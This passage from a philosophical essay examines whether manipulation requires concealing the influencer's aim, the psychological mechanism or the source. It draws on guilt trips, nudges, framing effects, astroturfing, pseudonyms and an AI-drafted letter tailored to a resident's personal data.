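Klenk warns against explaining such cases by saying that the voters break a norm, such as a norm against acting on disingenuous influences. Manipulating someone would then roughly mean trying to make them break a norm against being manipulated, which is circular. Bělohrad and Gorin can avoid this circularity because they place the requirement on the influencer and can state it without mentioning manipulation.

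### Nagging and peer pressure

A teenager who nags his parents for a phone makes both his aim and his motive obvious. Adolescents who press a friend to smoke also make their aim obvious. They may not say why they want him to smoke, but he would probably feel just as much pressure if they admitted that they wanted company in breaking a rule. Noggle adds a political example, the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a clear case of manipulation, yet it was obvious that its makers wanted people to vote against Barry Goldwater.

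A defender of the view can look for a subtle pretence, which many guilt trips contain. A father who tells his daughter to go and enjoy herself and not to worry about him presents himself as giving her permission, while he hopes to keep her at home. Bělohrad's account fits him well. It also fits the adolescents if they say they only want their friend to have a good time. But it doesn't fit a teenager who asks for a phone forty times, because the teenager isn't pretending to want anything else.

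Alternatively, the defender can deny that open pressure is manipulation. Bělohrad considers a case of Rudinow's in which a wife openly admits that she means to keep her husband at home by seducing him. Bělohrad argues that she can be explicit because she is certain he won't be able to resist. An influence that nobody can resist may belong in some other category, but that wouldn't exclude nagging, which parents resist every day. A defender who still insists that nagging is only pressure needs a reason besides its openness for excluding it, or he is assuming what he set out to prove.

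Whitfield replies that the manipulator only needs plausible deniability. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, also makes deniability one of three components of manipulation, along with an intention and an incentive to change someone's decision. But an intention can be deniable without being hidden. Suppose a manager tells an employee on the eve of a strike vote that he would hate to see anything affect her promotion. She knows what he means, and he can still deny that he meant it. Being able to deny it protects him from a complaint but doesn't make her any less wary, so the argument about scrutiny gives no reason to treat deniable intentions like hidden ones.

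Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be. If the manager only has to be able to fool outsiders, it doesn't matter what his employee knows, and the view no longer requires anything to be hidden from the target. If he has to be able to fool her, deniability amounts to hiding his intention from her, and nagging is again a counterexample, because the teenager can't plausibly deny to anyone that he wants a phone.

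The electoral map raises a similar problem. Noggle points out that a committee has good reason to present a partisan map as routine administration, and that this pretence may well be manipulative. But the map would have the same effect on the next election if the committee announced its partisan purpose. Whitfield seems committed to saying that the open version is not manipulation, even though the committee would still be exploiting the rules to gain seats, which is what made the map look manipulative.

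### Commission, surprise parties and reserve prices

Defining manipulation by hidden purposes also risks counting things that aren't manipulation. Noggle notes that people have reason to hide their intention to do almost anything others would object to, including stealing cars. Three cases that are more innocent are harder to dismiss.

A shop assistant describes two washing machines accurately and recommends the more expensive one, without mentioning that he earns commission on it. His interest in the sale is relevant to the customer, so he seems to violate Gorin's norm if we take it literally, although Gorin allows that how far the norm applies varies with context. Bělohrad's version fits the case better, because customers expect shop staff to want a sale, and so the assistant projects no false intention by staying silent. He would project one if he told the customer that he didn't mind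 which machine she bought and was only thinking of her.

Bělohrad's version has more trouble with surprise parties. Suppose a friend asks you to come over and help move a sofa, but thirty people are waiting behind it. She has gotten you to her house by projecting an intention she doesn't have, yet hardly anyone would complain. Kate Manne, a philosopher at Cornell, suggests a solution in *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a draft for the same 2012 workshop. Manne argues that people shouldn't intervene covertly in someone's life unless they can reasonably presume that the person would welcome it. She contrasts surprise parties with the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness, for instance by convincing a widow that her dead husband had wanted to come back to her. Amélie hardly knows most of these people, so she can't reasonably presume that they would welcome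 what she does.

A seller who hides her reserve price, the lowest price she will accept, needs a different excuse, because the buyer would not welcome her silence. Her excuse is that he is hiding his own limit too, and both of them understand that bargaining works this way. Even if she says she couldn't go below £200,000 when she would take £180,000, most people would call it a bluff. The excuse applies less clearly when a first-time buyer takes her literally.

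A better condition is that the influencer must give a false impression of her purpose that the target relies on, and the target must neither have accepted that kind of concealment nor be likely to welcome it. This excludes the silent shop assistant, the party and the ordinary negotiation. It still includes Iago, and it includes the bribed officials in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's story about cigarette warnings, because smokers rely on health officials to care about health. Carlos is borderline, since bosses at office parties presumably expect some flattery. Counting only purposes that would change the target's decision if she knew them would not exclude the party or the negotiation, because knowing about the party would spoil it and knowing the reserve price would lower the offer.

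The drawback of this repair is that, like the reliable-assumptions test, it makes the definition depend either on custom or on a moral judgement about what people should have to accept.

### When the manipulator doesn't know her own motive

In the discussion so far, the influencer has always known her own purpose. Klenk cites arguments by Manne and the philosopher Marcia Baron that people can manipulate others unintentionally, or at least unconsciously. In her draft, Manne says that manipulative behavior has to be intentional, but that intentional behavior need not be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person herself. In her later work on the subject, she writes of the opacity of motive.

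Suppose whenever a man mentions taking a job abroad, his mother starts talking about her bad hip. She sincerely believes she is only giving him her news, but she brings up the hip because it makes him feel guilty. Many people would call this manipulative, even if they blamed her less than someone who did it on purpose.

If the son doesn't see what is going on, her motive is hidden from him, though she isn't hiding it in any ordinary sense. On Bělohrad's view, she would not be manipulating him, because a manipulator must deliberately project a false intention and she believes in the one she projects. Yet the argument about scrutiny applies to her at least as well as to Iago. Her sincerity gives her son no reason to be suspicious, and she can't give herself away by lying badly. So if hidden purposes matter because they make the target less likely to scrutinize the influence, it should be enough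 that the target doesn't know the purpose, whether or not anyone conceals it.

Now suppose that the son recognises his mother's motive, although she doesn't, and feels guilty anyway. Her behaviour doesn't seem to become innocent because he understands it better than she does. This is a harder counterexample to answer than nagging, because something is hidden, though not from the target. Deniability comes closer to fitting the case, since someone unaware of a motive can deny it very convincingly, but her denial won't convince her son.

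### The letter that asks for more consultation

In the version of the bus-lane letter that best suits the outcome reading, the sender asks only for "more consultation" while hoping to stop the project and save the developer's parking spaces. The hidden aim matters because the resident may sign a petition believing that it will improve the bus lane, when the sender means to use her signature to block it. The hidden motive, the developer's interest in parking, doesn't make anything in the letter false. But if the resident knew about it, she would be more likely to wonder what the letter leaves out, such as whether ambulances could use the bus lane.

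This version is plausibly manipulative, and the outcome reading explains well why. The letter also meets the repaired condition, since the resident relies on a false impression of what the sender wants and has not agreed to be misled about it. But suppose the sender rewrites the opening to say that the letter comes on behalf of a developer who wants to stop the bus lane because he would lose parking spaces. The sender keeps the passage about ambulances and still doesn't tell her that he chose it with her father in mind. On the outcome reading, the letter can no longer be manipulative. This is hard to accept, because although she now knows what the sender wants and why, she still has no idea why this particular letter frightens her so much.

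## The view that the psychological mechanism must be hidden

On the mechanism reading, an influencer can tell the target what he wants and still manipulate her, as long as she doesn't know how he is affecting her mind. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version of this view in a 1981 article. In Noggle's summary, one person manipulates another when four conditions are met. He changes her tastes, values, choices or reasons. He does this by restricting or "structuring" her alternatives, for example by withholding information. She doesn't know or doesn't understand how he is affecting her choices. Finally, people would normally hold someone in his position morally responsible for the results. Ware thought the target's lack of awareness distinguished manipulation from other influences.

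Not knowing about an influence is different from not understanding it, though. A diner who never notices that anyone arranged the food in a cafeteria doesn't know about the influence. Another diner, who reads a sign saying that the manager arranged the food to encourage healthy eating, knows about the influence but doesn't understand it if she can't see why the position of a banana would make any difference to her. Ware's condition covers both diners, which makes it very broad. It also seems to cover some teaching, although Klenk mentions that Ware used hiddenness to distinguish manipulation from education. For example, a six-year-old who comes to love reading because her teacher picked funny books has no idea how that happened. The teacher also changed the child's tastes, limited the books on offer and is responsible for the result, so she seems to meet all four conditions.

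### Influences that work only because nobody notices them

In *Deception Unraveled* (2005), the philosopher Alan Strudler suggested something stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as describing manipulation as changing someone's behaviour by setting off a series of events that produces "the desired effect only because the person is unaware" of it. This dependence condition has two parts, and the second is a counterfactual:

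- The target is unaware of the chain of events through which the influence works.
- If she had been aware of it, and everything else had been the same, the influence would not have had the effect that the influencer wanted.

Not knowing the mechanism satisfies only the first part. When a friend tells you that the train leaves at six, you don't know how your brain turns the sound of her voice into a belief. If a neuroscientist explained it to you, you would still expect the train at six.

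*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens 2008) retells an example from the statistician Leonard Savage that does seem to satisfy both parts. People buying a car will often add an expensive radio, although they would never pay that much for the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they usually try to correct themselves. A salesman who brings up the radio just as the customer is signing for the car is therefore relying on her not noticing how the timing affects her.

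Strudler offered his condition as sufficient for manipulation and said that it was not exhaustive. The mechanism reading goes further, because it requires something like his condition to be necessary. It is doubtful that the condition is even sufficient. A nurse might ask a child about her dog just before giving an injection. The child holds still only because she doesn't realise why the nurse asked, but most people would call the nurse's question kind rather than manipulative.

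It also matters what "the desired effect" means. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, discuss a tax letter much like Minnesota's, which tells people that 90% of citizens have already filed. Some recipients follow the crowd without thinking. Others reason that it is only fair to pay if nearly everyone else does. If you told one of the crowd-followers how the letter was influencing him, he might still pay, but now because he thought it was fair. If only the payment counts, the letter didn't depend on his ignorance. But an influence can interfere with how someone decides without changing the choice, so the better question is whether the letter would have worked in the same way if he had known.

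A more serious problem is that some influences, such as the £9.99 price, still work on people who know about them. Ivanković and Engelen report a more extreme example from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which someone tells you that he is about to forcibly inject you with a love potion. Knowing about the potion wouldn't stop it from working, and it might make things worse, because you could notice yourself losing your agency. Now suppose he gives you the potion secretly. This looks like a very clear case of hidden influence, but it fails the second part of the dependence condition, since the potion would have worked even if you had known. It would be strange if being too strong for knowledge to stop kept an influence from counting as manipulation.

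The condition therefore needs revising. We can ask whether the target would have tried to discount or guard against the influence if she had been aware of the mechanism, rather than whether the influence would have failed. You would certainly have tried to guard against the potion.

### Motives the target doesn't know she has

The philosopher Eric Cave defines motive manipulation as influence that works by engaging motives of which the target is unaware. In papers from 2007 and 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, he calls these "non-concern motives" and distinguishes them from "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something.

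Suppose a man has always wanted his father's approval without admitting it to himself, and an older salesman gets him to buy an expensive watch by praising his judgement in a fatherly way. The customer knows the praise is meant to sell him the watch. He doesn't know that it works so well on him because he wants his father's approval, and he might not buy the watch if he did.

Cave does not claim that all manipulation works like this, and it would be a poor general definition. According to the encyclopedia, it would wrongly exclude everyday tactics such as guilt trips and exaggeration. Parents who guilt-trip their daughter, for example, usually appeal to a love that she knows she feels. The definition would also include too much if engaging an unconscious motive were enough for manipulation. Pupils may work hard partly because they want their teacher's approval more than they realise, but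 she isn't manipulating them when she praises good work. The watch case seems worse mainly because the customer would want to resist the praise if he understood its effect, and most pupils wouldn't.

### How much the target has to understand

A smoker looking at a photograph of diseased lungs may know that officials put it there to frighten her and that fear changes what people choose. She almost certainly doesn't know the detailed psychology, such as why a photograph frightens people more than a statistic does. Scientists may not know either. Ivanković and Engelen cite the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, who argues that many behavioural studies show that a change in presentation alters what people do, but not by what process. Someone can therefore influence people with a technique that nobody understands, as the developers of AI systems sometimes do. Anyone who says that the mechanism must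 be hidden faces the question Sunstein raises about cigarette warnings, which is whether a government must disclose the psychology too.

If an influence counts as hidden unless its target fully understands the psychological mechanism, nearly every influence is hidden. When a friend tells you a restaurant has closed, her tone and expression affect whether you believe her, but you couldn't say how much. When someone urges you to imagine yourself in your neighbour's place, you can't describe how the imagined feeling moves you. An interviewer doesn't know how much a candidate's suit has raised her opinion of him. If ordinary testimony, moral appeals and dressing for an interview all count as manipulation, calling an influence manipulative no longer criticises it.

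If a rough understanding of the mechanism is enough to make it not hidden, a lot of exploitation won't count as manipulation. Sunstein gives the example of American banks that wanted customers to opt in to costly overdraft programmes after the Federal Reserve issued a new regulation. Some of them wrote "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". The wording takes advantage of loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Customers presumably knew that the bank wanted them to sign up and that people hate losing things. But few would have noticed that the bank was describing a service it wanted to sell them as something they already had.

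Neither standard is satisfactory, and choosing a level of detail between them probably won't help, because a customer who knows very little about loss aversion can still recognize how the bank's letter is meant to influence her, while a psychologist who has studied it for years can fail to notice on a busy morning.

### Announcing a method and noticing it at work

Nudges are good test cases because their designers often mean well and have no reason to lie, so any complaint about hiding must be about the mechanism. Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges but reject subliminal images, even when a government announces that it will use them. Bovens asks how the two differ. He imagines officials who splice pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme popular with people who eat badly. Announcing the policy would create what he calls type transparency, because citizens would know what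 kind of method the government was using, but not token transparency, because no viewer could notice any particular image. A diner in a cafeteria, by contrast, can see that the fruit is at the front.

A cafeteria could go further and put up a sign. Bovens drafts one explaining that people tend to take what comes first, that many customers are struggling to lose weight, and that the healthier snacks therefore come first. He doesn't require the sign, because he thinks such techniques work best when people are unaware of them, an assumption researchers have since tested in trials. He requires only that "a watchful person would be able to identify the intention" behind the arrangement and object if the government is overstepping its mandate.

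Bovens offers this proposal to settle which nudges a government may use, not to test whether something is manipulation. He describes nudging in general as a manipulation of people's choices, including the nudges he permits. His watchful person also has to recognise only the intention, which is closer to the outcome reading. A diner could guess that the manager wants her to eat fruit without realising that the fruit's position will affect her. For the mechanism to be in the open, she must be able to work that out too.

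Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, asks people to watch for nudges with "not unreasonable effort and understanding". Ivanković and Engelen think this standard needs more detail. Governments limited to nudges that people can spot without special effort would have to give up most of those that rely on bias. But if people had to train themselves to spot every nudge, choices about snacks would take up attention they need for more important decisions. Experts could watch for nudges on everyone's behalf, but people who depend on that protection are not fully in charge of their own choices.

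Ivanković and Engelen prefer a society in which people learn the basics of bias, the government publishes a register of its nudges, citizens debate the nudges' aims, and experts warn the public when necessary. People could then relax about nudges whose aims they share and look up the others.

That may be a good way to make nudging legitimate, but we can't use it to determine whether an influence is hidden from a particular person. A patient about to sign a consent form won't consult a register. Even if she had read it last year and knew that surgeons sometimes choose their figures carefully, she could still fail to notice her own surgeon doing it.

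### The surgeon and the cafeteria

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Suppose a surgeon who knows this quotes the survival rate because he believes the operation is best for his patient. The table compares him with a manager who puts fruit at eye level, under five standards for what counts as revealing the mechanism.

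| What would bring the mechanism into the open | 90% survival rate | Fruit at eye level |
|---|---|---|
| The target understands the psychology in full | Hidden | Hidden |
| She has a rough idea that presentation affects choices | Open | Open |
| The hospital or cafeteria announces that it uses such methods | Open | Open |
| A watchful person could spot this instance and roughly how it works | Probably hidden | Open |
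| She would not discount the influence if she understood it | Depends on the patient | Depends on the diner |

The first three standards give the same result for the surgeon and the manager, but the watchful person standard shows a difference. A diner who looks along the counter can see that the fruit and salad are within easy reach and the cakes are behind them, though Ivanković and Engelen think that most people miss this pattern. The patient hears only one sentence. She can work out that 10% of patients die, but she can't tell whether the surgeon chose his figure to steer her or out of habit. He had to describe the risk somehow, and even if he gave both figures, one would have to come first. She also can't observe how she would have felt if he had said it the other way round. Thinking harder may not help, since Ivanković and Engelen quote the psychologists LeBoeuf and Shafir as concluding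 that framing effects are likely to persist "even among careful thinkers".

The surgeon might say that he can't be blamed for triggering a bias, since any wording would have triggered one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this sort of defence. Passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival job candidate out through the closing doors.

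De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge they haven't noticed. For example, someone who dislikes fruit will walk past fruit placed to nudge her, whether or not she knows why it is there. So a hidden mechanism doesn't always give the influencer much power, and it makes sense to ask what the target would have done if she had known about it.

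The revised dependence condition gives different answers for different people. One patient would have the operation whichever figure she heard, so the surgeon's wording had no effect on her decision. Another would consent if told of a 90% chance of survival but refuse if told of a 10% risk of death. The mechanism is hidden from her in a way that matters, because she would want to reconsider if she learned that the wording had decided the matter. In the cafeteria, a diner who is trying to lose weight may be glad of the help, but one who had no wish to change his diet might be annoyed to learn that he took an apple because of the height of a shelf.

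### The most defensible standard and its costs

The best version of the mechanism reading combines the revised dependence condition with Schmidt's idea of reasonable effort. A mechanism is hidden when the target doesn't recognise how the influence is working on her on this occasion, couldn't recognise it with reasonable effort, and would have discounted it or guarded against it if she had recognised it.

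This deals with the problem of levels, because we no longer need to fix in advance how much psychology the person being influenced must know. We only ask whether some plain description of the influence would have put her on her guard. The smoker already knows that the photograph is meant to frighten her, and a lecture on the neuroscience of fear probably wouldn't change her response, so nothing relevant is hidden. Many of the bank's customers would have been on their guard if they had been told, "They call it losing because that sounds worse than not buying."

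This view also makes sense of two of Sunstein's judgements that otherwise look inconsistent. He thinks the banks' customers could reasonably complain of manipulation. But when officials tell households how much they will lose by not saving energy, he thinks there is a good argument that this is not manipulation, because people can still assess the overall effects. Bank customers could do that too. The difference is more likely that a household that learned why the officials chose those words would probably not mind, because it wants to save money anyway, whereas a customer about to pay for an expensive overdraft would mind.

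The view also gives sensible results for job interviews. Every interviewer knows that candidates dress up to make a good impression, and she can allow for it. Sunstein goes further, saying that a job-seeker who has studied social influence may use what he has learned, within limits, because both sides understand what an interview is for. That seems too generous if the candidate copies the interviewer's gestures because he has read that this builds trust. She knows that he wants her to like him, but she doesn't know that he is copying her, and she would surely discount it if she did.

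The standard has problems. The same sentence can manipulate one patient and not the next, and the surgeon may have no way to tell which patient is which. He could go by what most of his patients would want to know, but he would sometimes be wrong about a particular patient. We also have to judge how people would react to knowledge they don't have, and they may not be able to tell us reliably. What counts as reasonable attention depends partly on custom, a weakness the standard shares with the reliable-assumptions test. And if the surgeon admits that he is quoting the survival rate because it sounds better, but it still sways his patient, the mechanism reading implies that he hasn't manipulated her. Anyone who thinks he has must give up the claim that the mechanism has to be hidden.

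### The letter that mentions ambulances

In the version of the bus-lane letter that is open about the developer and his parking spaces but not about the resident's father, the resident can tell that the ambulances are there to worry her, and she knows that worry changes people's minds. But however carefully she reads, she can't tell that the sender chose ambulances specifically for her, so she takes the emphasis on them as a sign of what is most wrong with the plan. If she knew that the sender had looked for whatever would frighten her most, and might have written to her neighbour about something else, she would have good reason to stop treating the emphasis as a sign of anything and to ask how often ambulances use the street.

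A letter's sender may disclose his purpose without telling the reader that he wrote about ambulances because he believes she looks after someone with a heart condition. If knowing this would have made her discount the letter, its mechanism is hidden from her, and it seems right to call the letter manipulative. In that case, manipulation doesn't require a hidden purpose. Small print saying "we use data to personalise our letters" wouldn't fix this, because it wouldn't show her where he had used the method. He would have to tell her why he wrote about ambulances.

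She might throw that letter away, or she might think that her father really could need an ambulance one night and oppose the bus lane for that reason. If she would have reacted in the second way, the sender who kept quiet about her father didn't manipulate her by choosing ambulances. He found the argument that mattered most to her, although she could still object to how he found it.

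## The view that the source must be hidden

The resident who receives the bus-lane letter could find out what the sender wants, and why he wrote about ambulances, without finding out who the letter comes from. On the source reading, the letter's source must be hidden for it to count as manipulation. Klenk raises this reading as a possibility, along with its consequence that all undeclared AI-generated influence would be manipulative, but doesn't defend it.

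That consequence follows only if hiding the source is sufficient for manipulation. If it is merely necessary, an undeclared AI text could still be harmless, such as a reminder about a dental appointment. But it would also follow, awkwardly, that a machine could never manipulate someone who knew it was a machine. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that draws on a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of the meal he ordered. The user knows he is dealing with a machine, yet the message still looks like a guilt trip. Among humans, Iago is the obvious counterexample, because Othello never doubts who is speaking to him.

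So not every manipulator hides the source. The source could still be one of several facts that, when hidden, can make an influence manipulative. Testing that weaker claim requires being careful about what "source" means.

### Four meanings of "source"

The source of a message can be whoever drafted it, whoever answers for it if it turns out to be false or unfair, whoever paid for it, or the process that selected or tailored it. A message's source often differs depending on which of these is meant.

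| | The bus-lane letter | A politician's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the words | An AI model | A speechwriter |
| Who stands behind them | The residents' group that signed, if it exists | The politician |
| Who paid | The developer | Her party |
| What process selected or tailored them | A search of data about the resident | Focus groups |

The audience at a political speech usually knows only that the politician endorses it, and hardly anyone minds. If hiding any of the four counted as hiding the source, nearly every political speech would be a hidden influence.

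### What a name tells the reader

The best arguments for taking the source seriously come from writing on anonymity, marketing or the labelling of AI content, rather than from attempts to define manipulation. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, describes four kinds of information people use to judge a claim: what they know about the speaker, how he said it, the subject and the context. Anonymity removes most of what they know about the speaker and his manner, and often obscures the context. Goldberg imagines someone coming across a web page about a place she knows nothing about. The page is coherent and there is no apparent ulterior motive, but she has no idea who wrote it. If the author had made everything up, she probably wouldn't have noticed.

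Goldberg particularly stresses accountability. People trust a *New York Times* reporter they have never heard of because the paper will go to great lengths to protect its reputation. An anonymous writer risks much less by exaggerating, and readers who realise this have a general reason to be sceptical. But they have this reason only because they know the writer is anonymous, which a false name would conceal.

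A speaker's interests matter because they affect whether he would have said the same thing anyway. Every sentence in the bus-lane letter is true, but the three held-up ambulances might be typical or the only ones that year. Suppose a neighbour with nothing to gain is six times as likely to write such a letter if the delays are serious as if they aren't. If a resident starts out 50% confident that the delays are serious, the fact that he wrote should raise her confidence to about 86%. A developer who would lose parking spaces would have sent the letter either way, so his sending it should leave her at 50%.

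Much of this is about motive, which the outcome reading already covers. To see whether the source matters by itself, we need a case where the motive is open. Suppose an accountant posts health advice online under the name of an invented cardiologist. He says he wants strangers to eat less salt because his brother died of a stroke, and this is true. His readers know what he wants and why, and they know they are deferring to what they take to be a doctor's expertise, but they don't know that the doctor is invented. He has certainly deceived them, and it seems natural to say that he has also manipulated them. A defender of the mechanism reading could say that the readers misunderstood how the post influenced them, but that would stretch "mechanism" to cover any false belief an influencer relies on.

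Knowing who sent a message also lets people count how many others share its view. Ten letters are evidence that a neighbourhood is worried if ten neighbours wrote them, but not if one company did. In the mid-1990s an American group called the National Smokers' Alliance campaigned against restrictions on smoking. It looked like the work of disgruntled smokers, but U of T Magazine's *Astroturfing* reports that the tobacco company Philip Morris had created it. Similarly, Fisher (2024) argues in *Something AI Should Tell You* that if AI bots rather than people were promoting a change to Britain's voting system, we would be right to discount the view, because bots don't get a vote.

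### When readers can judge the argument without the author

One might reply that a good argument is good whoever wrote it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) calls this idea "text screens off thought", which means that once you have the words, it makes no difference what thinking produced them. The essay rejects the idea on the grounds that readers care primarily about the mind behind the words. This is true when they are reading an apology, but much less so when they are reading a proof.

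The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes at length, accepts that "a sound argument is a sound argument". But he argues that because readers have limited time and expertise, it helps them to have evidence about how good the evidence is. Knowing that an expert chose the words gives them a reason to read on and to trust the details. A commenter, Matthew Braham, asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would therefore not be worth reading. It clearly would be, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on what found it. Most people couldn't check such a proof themselves, so they need to know who or what did, but they don't need to know who wrote it.

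The Federalist Papers are a more typical mixture. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these essays in 1787 and 1788 under the name "Publius" to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton was open about this aim, but he told readers in the first essay that he would keep his motives to himself and that everyone could judge his arguments. That is reasonable for an argument about why a large republic might control factions better than a small one, but less so for assurances about how the new courts would behave, which readers had to take partly on trust. Hamilton and Madison had also been delegates to the convention that drafted the Constitution. Readers who knew this would have had reason to trust Publius more about what the clauses meant, but less about whether to adopt them.

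Even so, it would be odd to say that Publius manipulated New York by withholding three names. A distinction in *Sincerely, Anonymous* (Paterson 2020) helps explain why. Some speakers want the audience to notice that they are hiding their identity, as when someone wears a mask or leaves a letter unsigned. Readers who saw "Publius", or the "Cato" and "Brutus" of other American writers, could tell that someone was withholding a name, and could be as sceptical as they liked. But when the novelist Mary Ann Evans called herself George Eliot, the name sounded natural and gave readers no sign that anything was missing. There are also good reasons to tolerate open anonymity. Whistleblowers need it, and the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold argues that holding internet users accountable can make it harder to spread true beliefs and detect errors.

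How a text was produced can matter even when the text is pure argument. If an argument convinces you, that is normally some evidence that it is sound. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that this evidence would weaken if AI became far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful, because bad arguments would then convince you too. The evidence similarly weakens when a sender tests a thousand drafts and posts the most convincing one. A reader who checks every step can ignore this, but most readers rely partly on whether an argument seems convincing. They would have reason to be more careful if they knew that someone had selected the argument for that quality.

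Such a reader doesn't understand why the text is affecting her, so the mechanism reading already covers her case. It also covers the use of the resident's data to choose a theme. Companies may have deceived people about this process earlier. *Machine Learning Manipulation as Treachery* argues that data companies such as Facebook did so when they collected users' data, by giving a false impression of what recommendation systems were for. That deception would be wrong even if the companies never used the data to influence anyone.

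### Ghostwriters, translators and spell-checkers

Readers of a translated novel may never notice the translator's name, although the translator chose every word. If he had slipped in his own opinions, readers would complain that the novelist never expressed them. Translators and speechwriters both stay in the background, while someone the audience knows answers for the content.

Fisher takes this view of some AI text. When a person copies text from ChatGPT into a social media post and adopts it as her own, Fisher thinks it becomes a genuine part of her expression and sees no argument for labelling it. *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a person who uses an AI model to draft a research paper can, under specific conditions, be like its senior author. Schwitzgebel doubts that adopting a text is so easy. He says that people who approve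 a finished draft accept words that are only roughly right, whereas people who write for themselves have to think about each word.

His doubt suggests a limit on when someone can count as standing behind a text. Goldberg observes that when someone makes a claim, listeners may ask how he knows, and he has some obligation to answer. A politician who has read and understood her speech can answer, but a campaign that posts ten thousand AI-written letters that nobody has read can't, even if they are signed with a real name.

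The exceptions are cases where people treat the words as evidence about whoever drafted them. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the author of letters that Cyrano writes and Christian signs. Christian loves her too, but he couldn't have written them. According to Digital Today, people needn't disclose a spell-checker in ordinary writing but shouldn't use one in a spelling test. Academic journals also give credit for the writing itself, and the editor of *Ethics* has proposed that authors put borrowed AI text in quotation marks, according to Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. Macquarie University's *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it* discusses a more difficult case, in which a friend too grief-stricken to write a eulogy in time endorses an AI's draft as his own. It concludes that his silence may be permissible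 but is still an objectionable kind of deception.

Outside these exceptions, hiding an AI drafter deprives the reader of something only if the AI's involvement is a good reason to read the text differently. Fisher thinks it is, partly because language models make different mistakes from people, such as citing articles that don't exist. She accepts that the argument from inaccuracy is weaker for text than for images. Her reasons also depend on how good the models are, and the models keep improving. If AI drafts became more accurate than the developer's own, a resident who learned that a model had written the letter would have reason to trust it more. A sender who didn't mention the model would then lose influence.

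### Saying nothing and posing as someone else

An influencer can hide the source by not mentioning it or by making a false claim about it. *Keeping up with The Joneses*, an article about stealth marketing, calls the first secrecy and the second misrepresentation. A sender who omits his name is being secretive. In one of Klenk's examples, a scammer misrepresents himself by texting a parent as if he were her child in distress, and she sends money she would never have sent to a stranger.

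But people can misrepresent themselves without saying anything false. In 2002, according to strategy+business, Sony Ericsson hired dozens of actors to pose as tourists in ten American cities and ask passers-by to take pictures with one of its camera phones. Someone who took a picture would have thought she was helping a stranger, when she was trying out a product. A fake customer review misleads readers in the same way, and native advertising can do so through its layout, which imitates the articles or posts around it. Readers who miss the word "sponsored" take the ad for something a journalist chose to write about.

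Silence can mislead in much the same way when the relationship between two people already suggests an answer. Kennett and Matthews (2008), in *What's the buzz?*, discuss undercover marketing in which a friend encourages you to buy a product she shows you but conceals her commercial interest. You assume that friends recommend things because they like them, and she relies on that assumption. The shop assistant who keeps quiet about his commission does not benefit from such a mistake. So the important question is whether the influencer created, or is knowingly exploiting, a false belief the target has about the source, whatever he has said.

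### The letter signed by a residents' group

Who stands behind a message is the fact about its source that most plausibly belongs in a definition of manipulation. Who drafted it matters only when the words serve as evidence about the drafter, or when nobody else can answer for them. Who paid for it matters mainly as a clue to motive, and the process used to tailor the words matters mainly through its effect on the reader. A plausible condition is that the influencer creates or knowingly exploits a false impression of who stands behind the message, or of how many people independently do, and that the target gives the message more weight as a result. This covers the invented cardiologist and the National Smokers' Alliance, but not Publius or the translator.

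This condition also covers George Eliot. Her pseudonym gave her more influence over readers who would have taken a woman's novels less seriously, but it is hard to say she manipulated them, because their reason for discounting her would have been a prejudice. The condition must therefore be limited to cases where the target would have had good reason to give the source less weight, and applying it means judging which facts about a source are relevant. A sender who hides that a machine wrote a text is in roughly George Eliot's position if readers would discount the text only because they dislike machines. He is closer to the false cardiologist if they would have good grounds to doubt it.

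Suppose the bus-lane letter says that it comes from a business that wants to stop the lane to keep its parking spaces. It also says that the sender chose the passage about ambulances because data suggested that the resident looks after her father. It doesn't name the business or mention the AI model. The resident might resent not knowing whom to complain to, but she can see that a name is missing and be as suspicious of the letter as she likes. Leaving out the model doesn't seem to make the letter manipulative either, as long as someone at the business has read it and would answer for it.

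Suppose the letter makes the same admissions but is signed by an invented residents' group, so she imagines shopkeepers on her own street who are worried about losing customers. She would reasonably give their opinion more weight than a developer's, since they live with the traffic and have to face their neighbours afterwards. This letter is manipulative, even though the sender has told her what he wants, why he wants it and how he chose his theme. If the group were real and its members had opposed the bus lane before the developer offered to pay the postage, the letter would express their own view, and the hidden payment would matter much less.

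## The view that nothing need be hidden

Suppose the sender of the bus-lane letter discloses everything. In the letter, he names the developer and mentions his parking spaces, admits that an AI model wrote it, and explains that it focuses on ambulances because the resident seems to look after a father with a heart condition. She reads all this and resents it, but the letter still frightens her into opposing the bus lane. On all three readings, the sender has not manipulated her. If he has, then manipulation doesn't require hiding the aim, the mechanism or the source, and perhaps doesn't require hiding anything.

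### Six open cases

Klenk quotes an example of a guilt trip from a 2014 chapter by Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York City, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps saying things like, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" He knows this will make her feel extremely guilty, and he thinks she should. She cancels the trip. Klenk adds that she would probably have cancelled even if Mike had admitted what he was doing.

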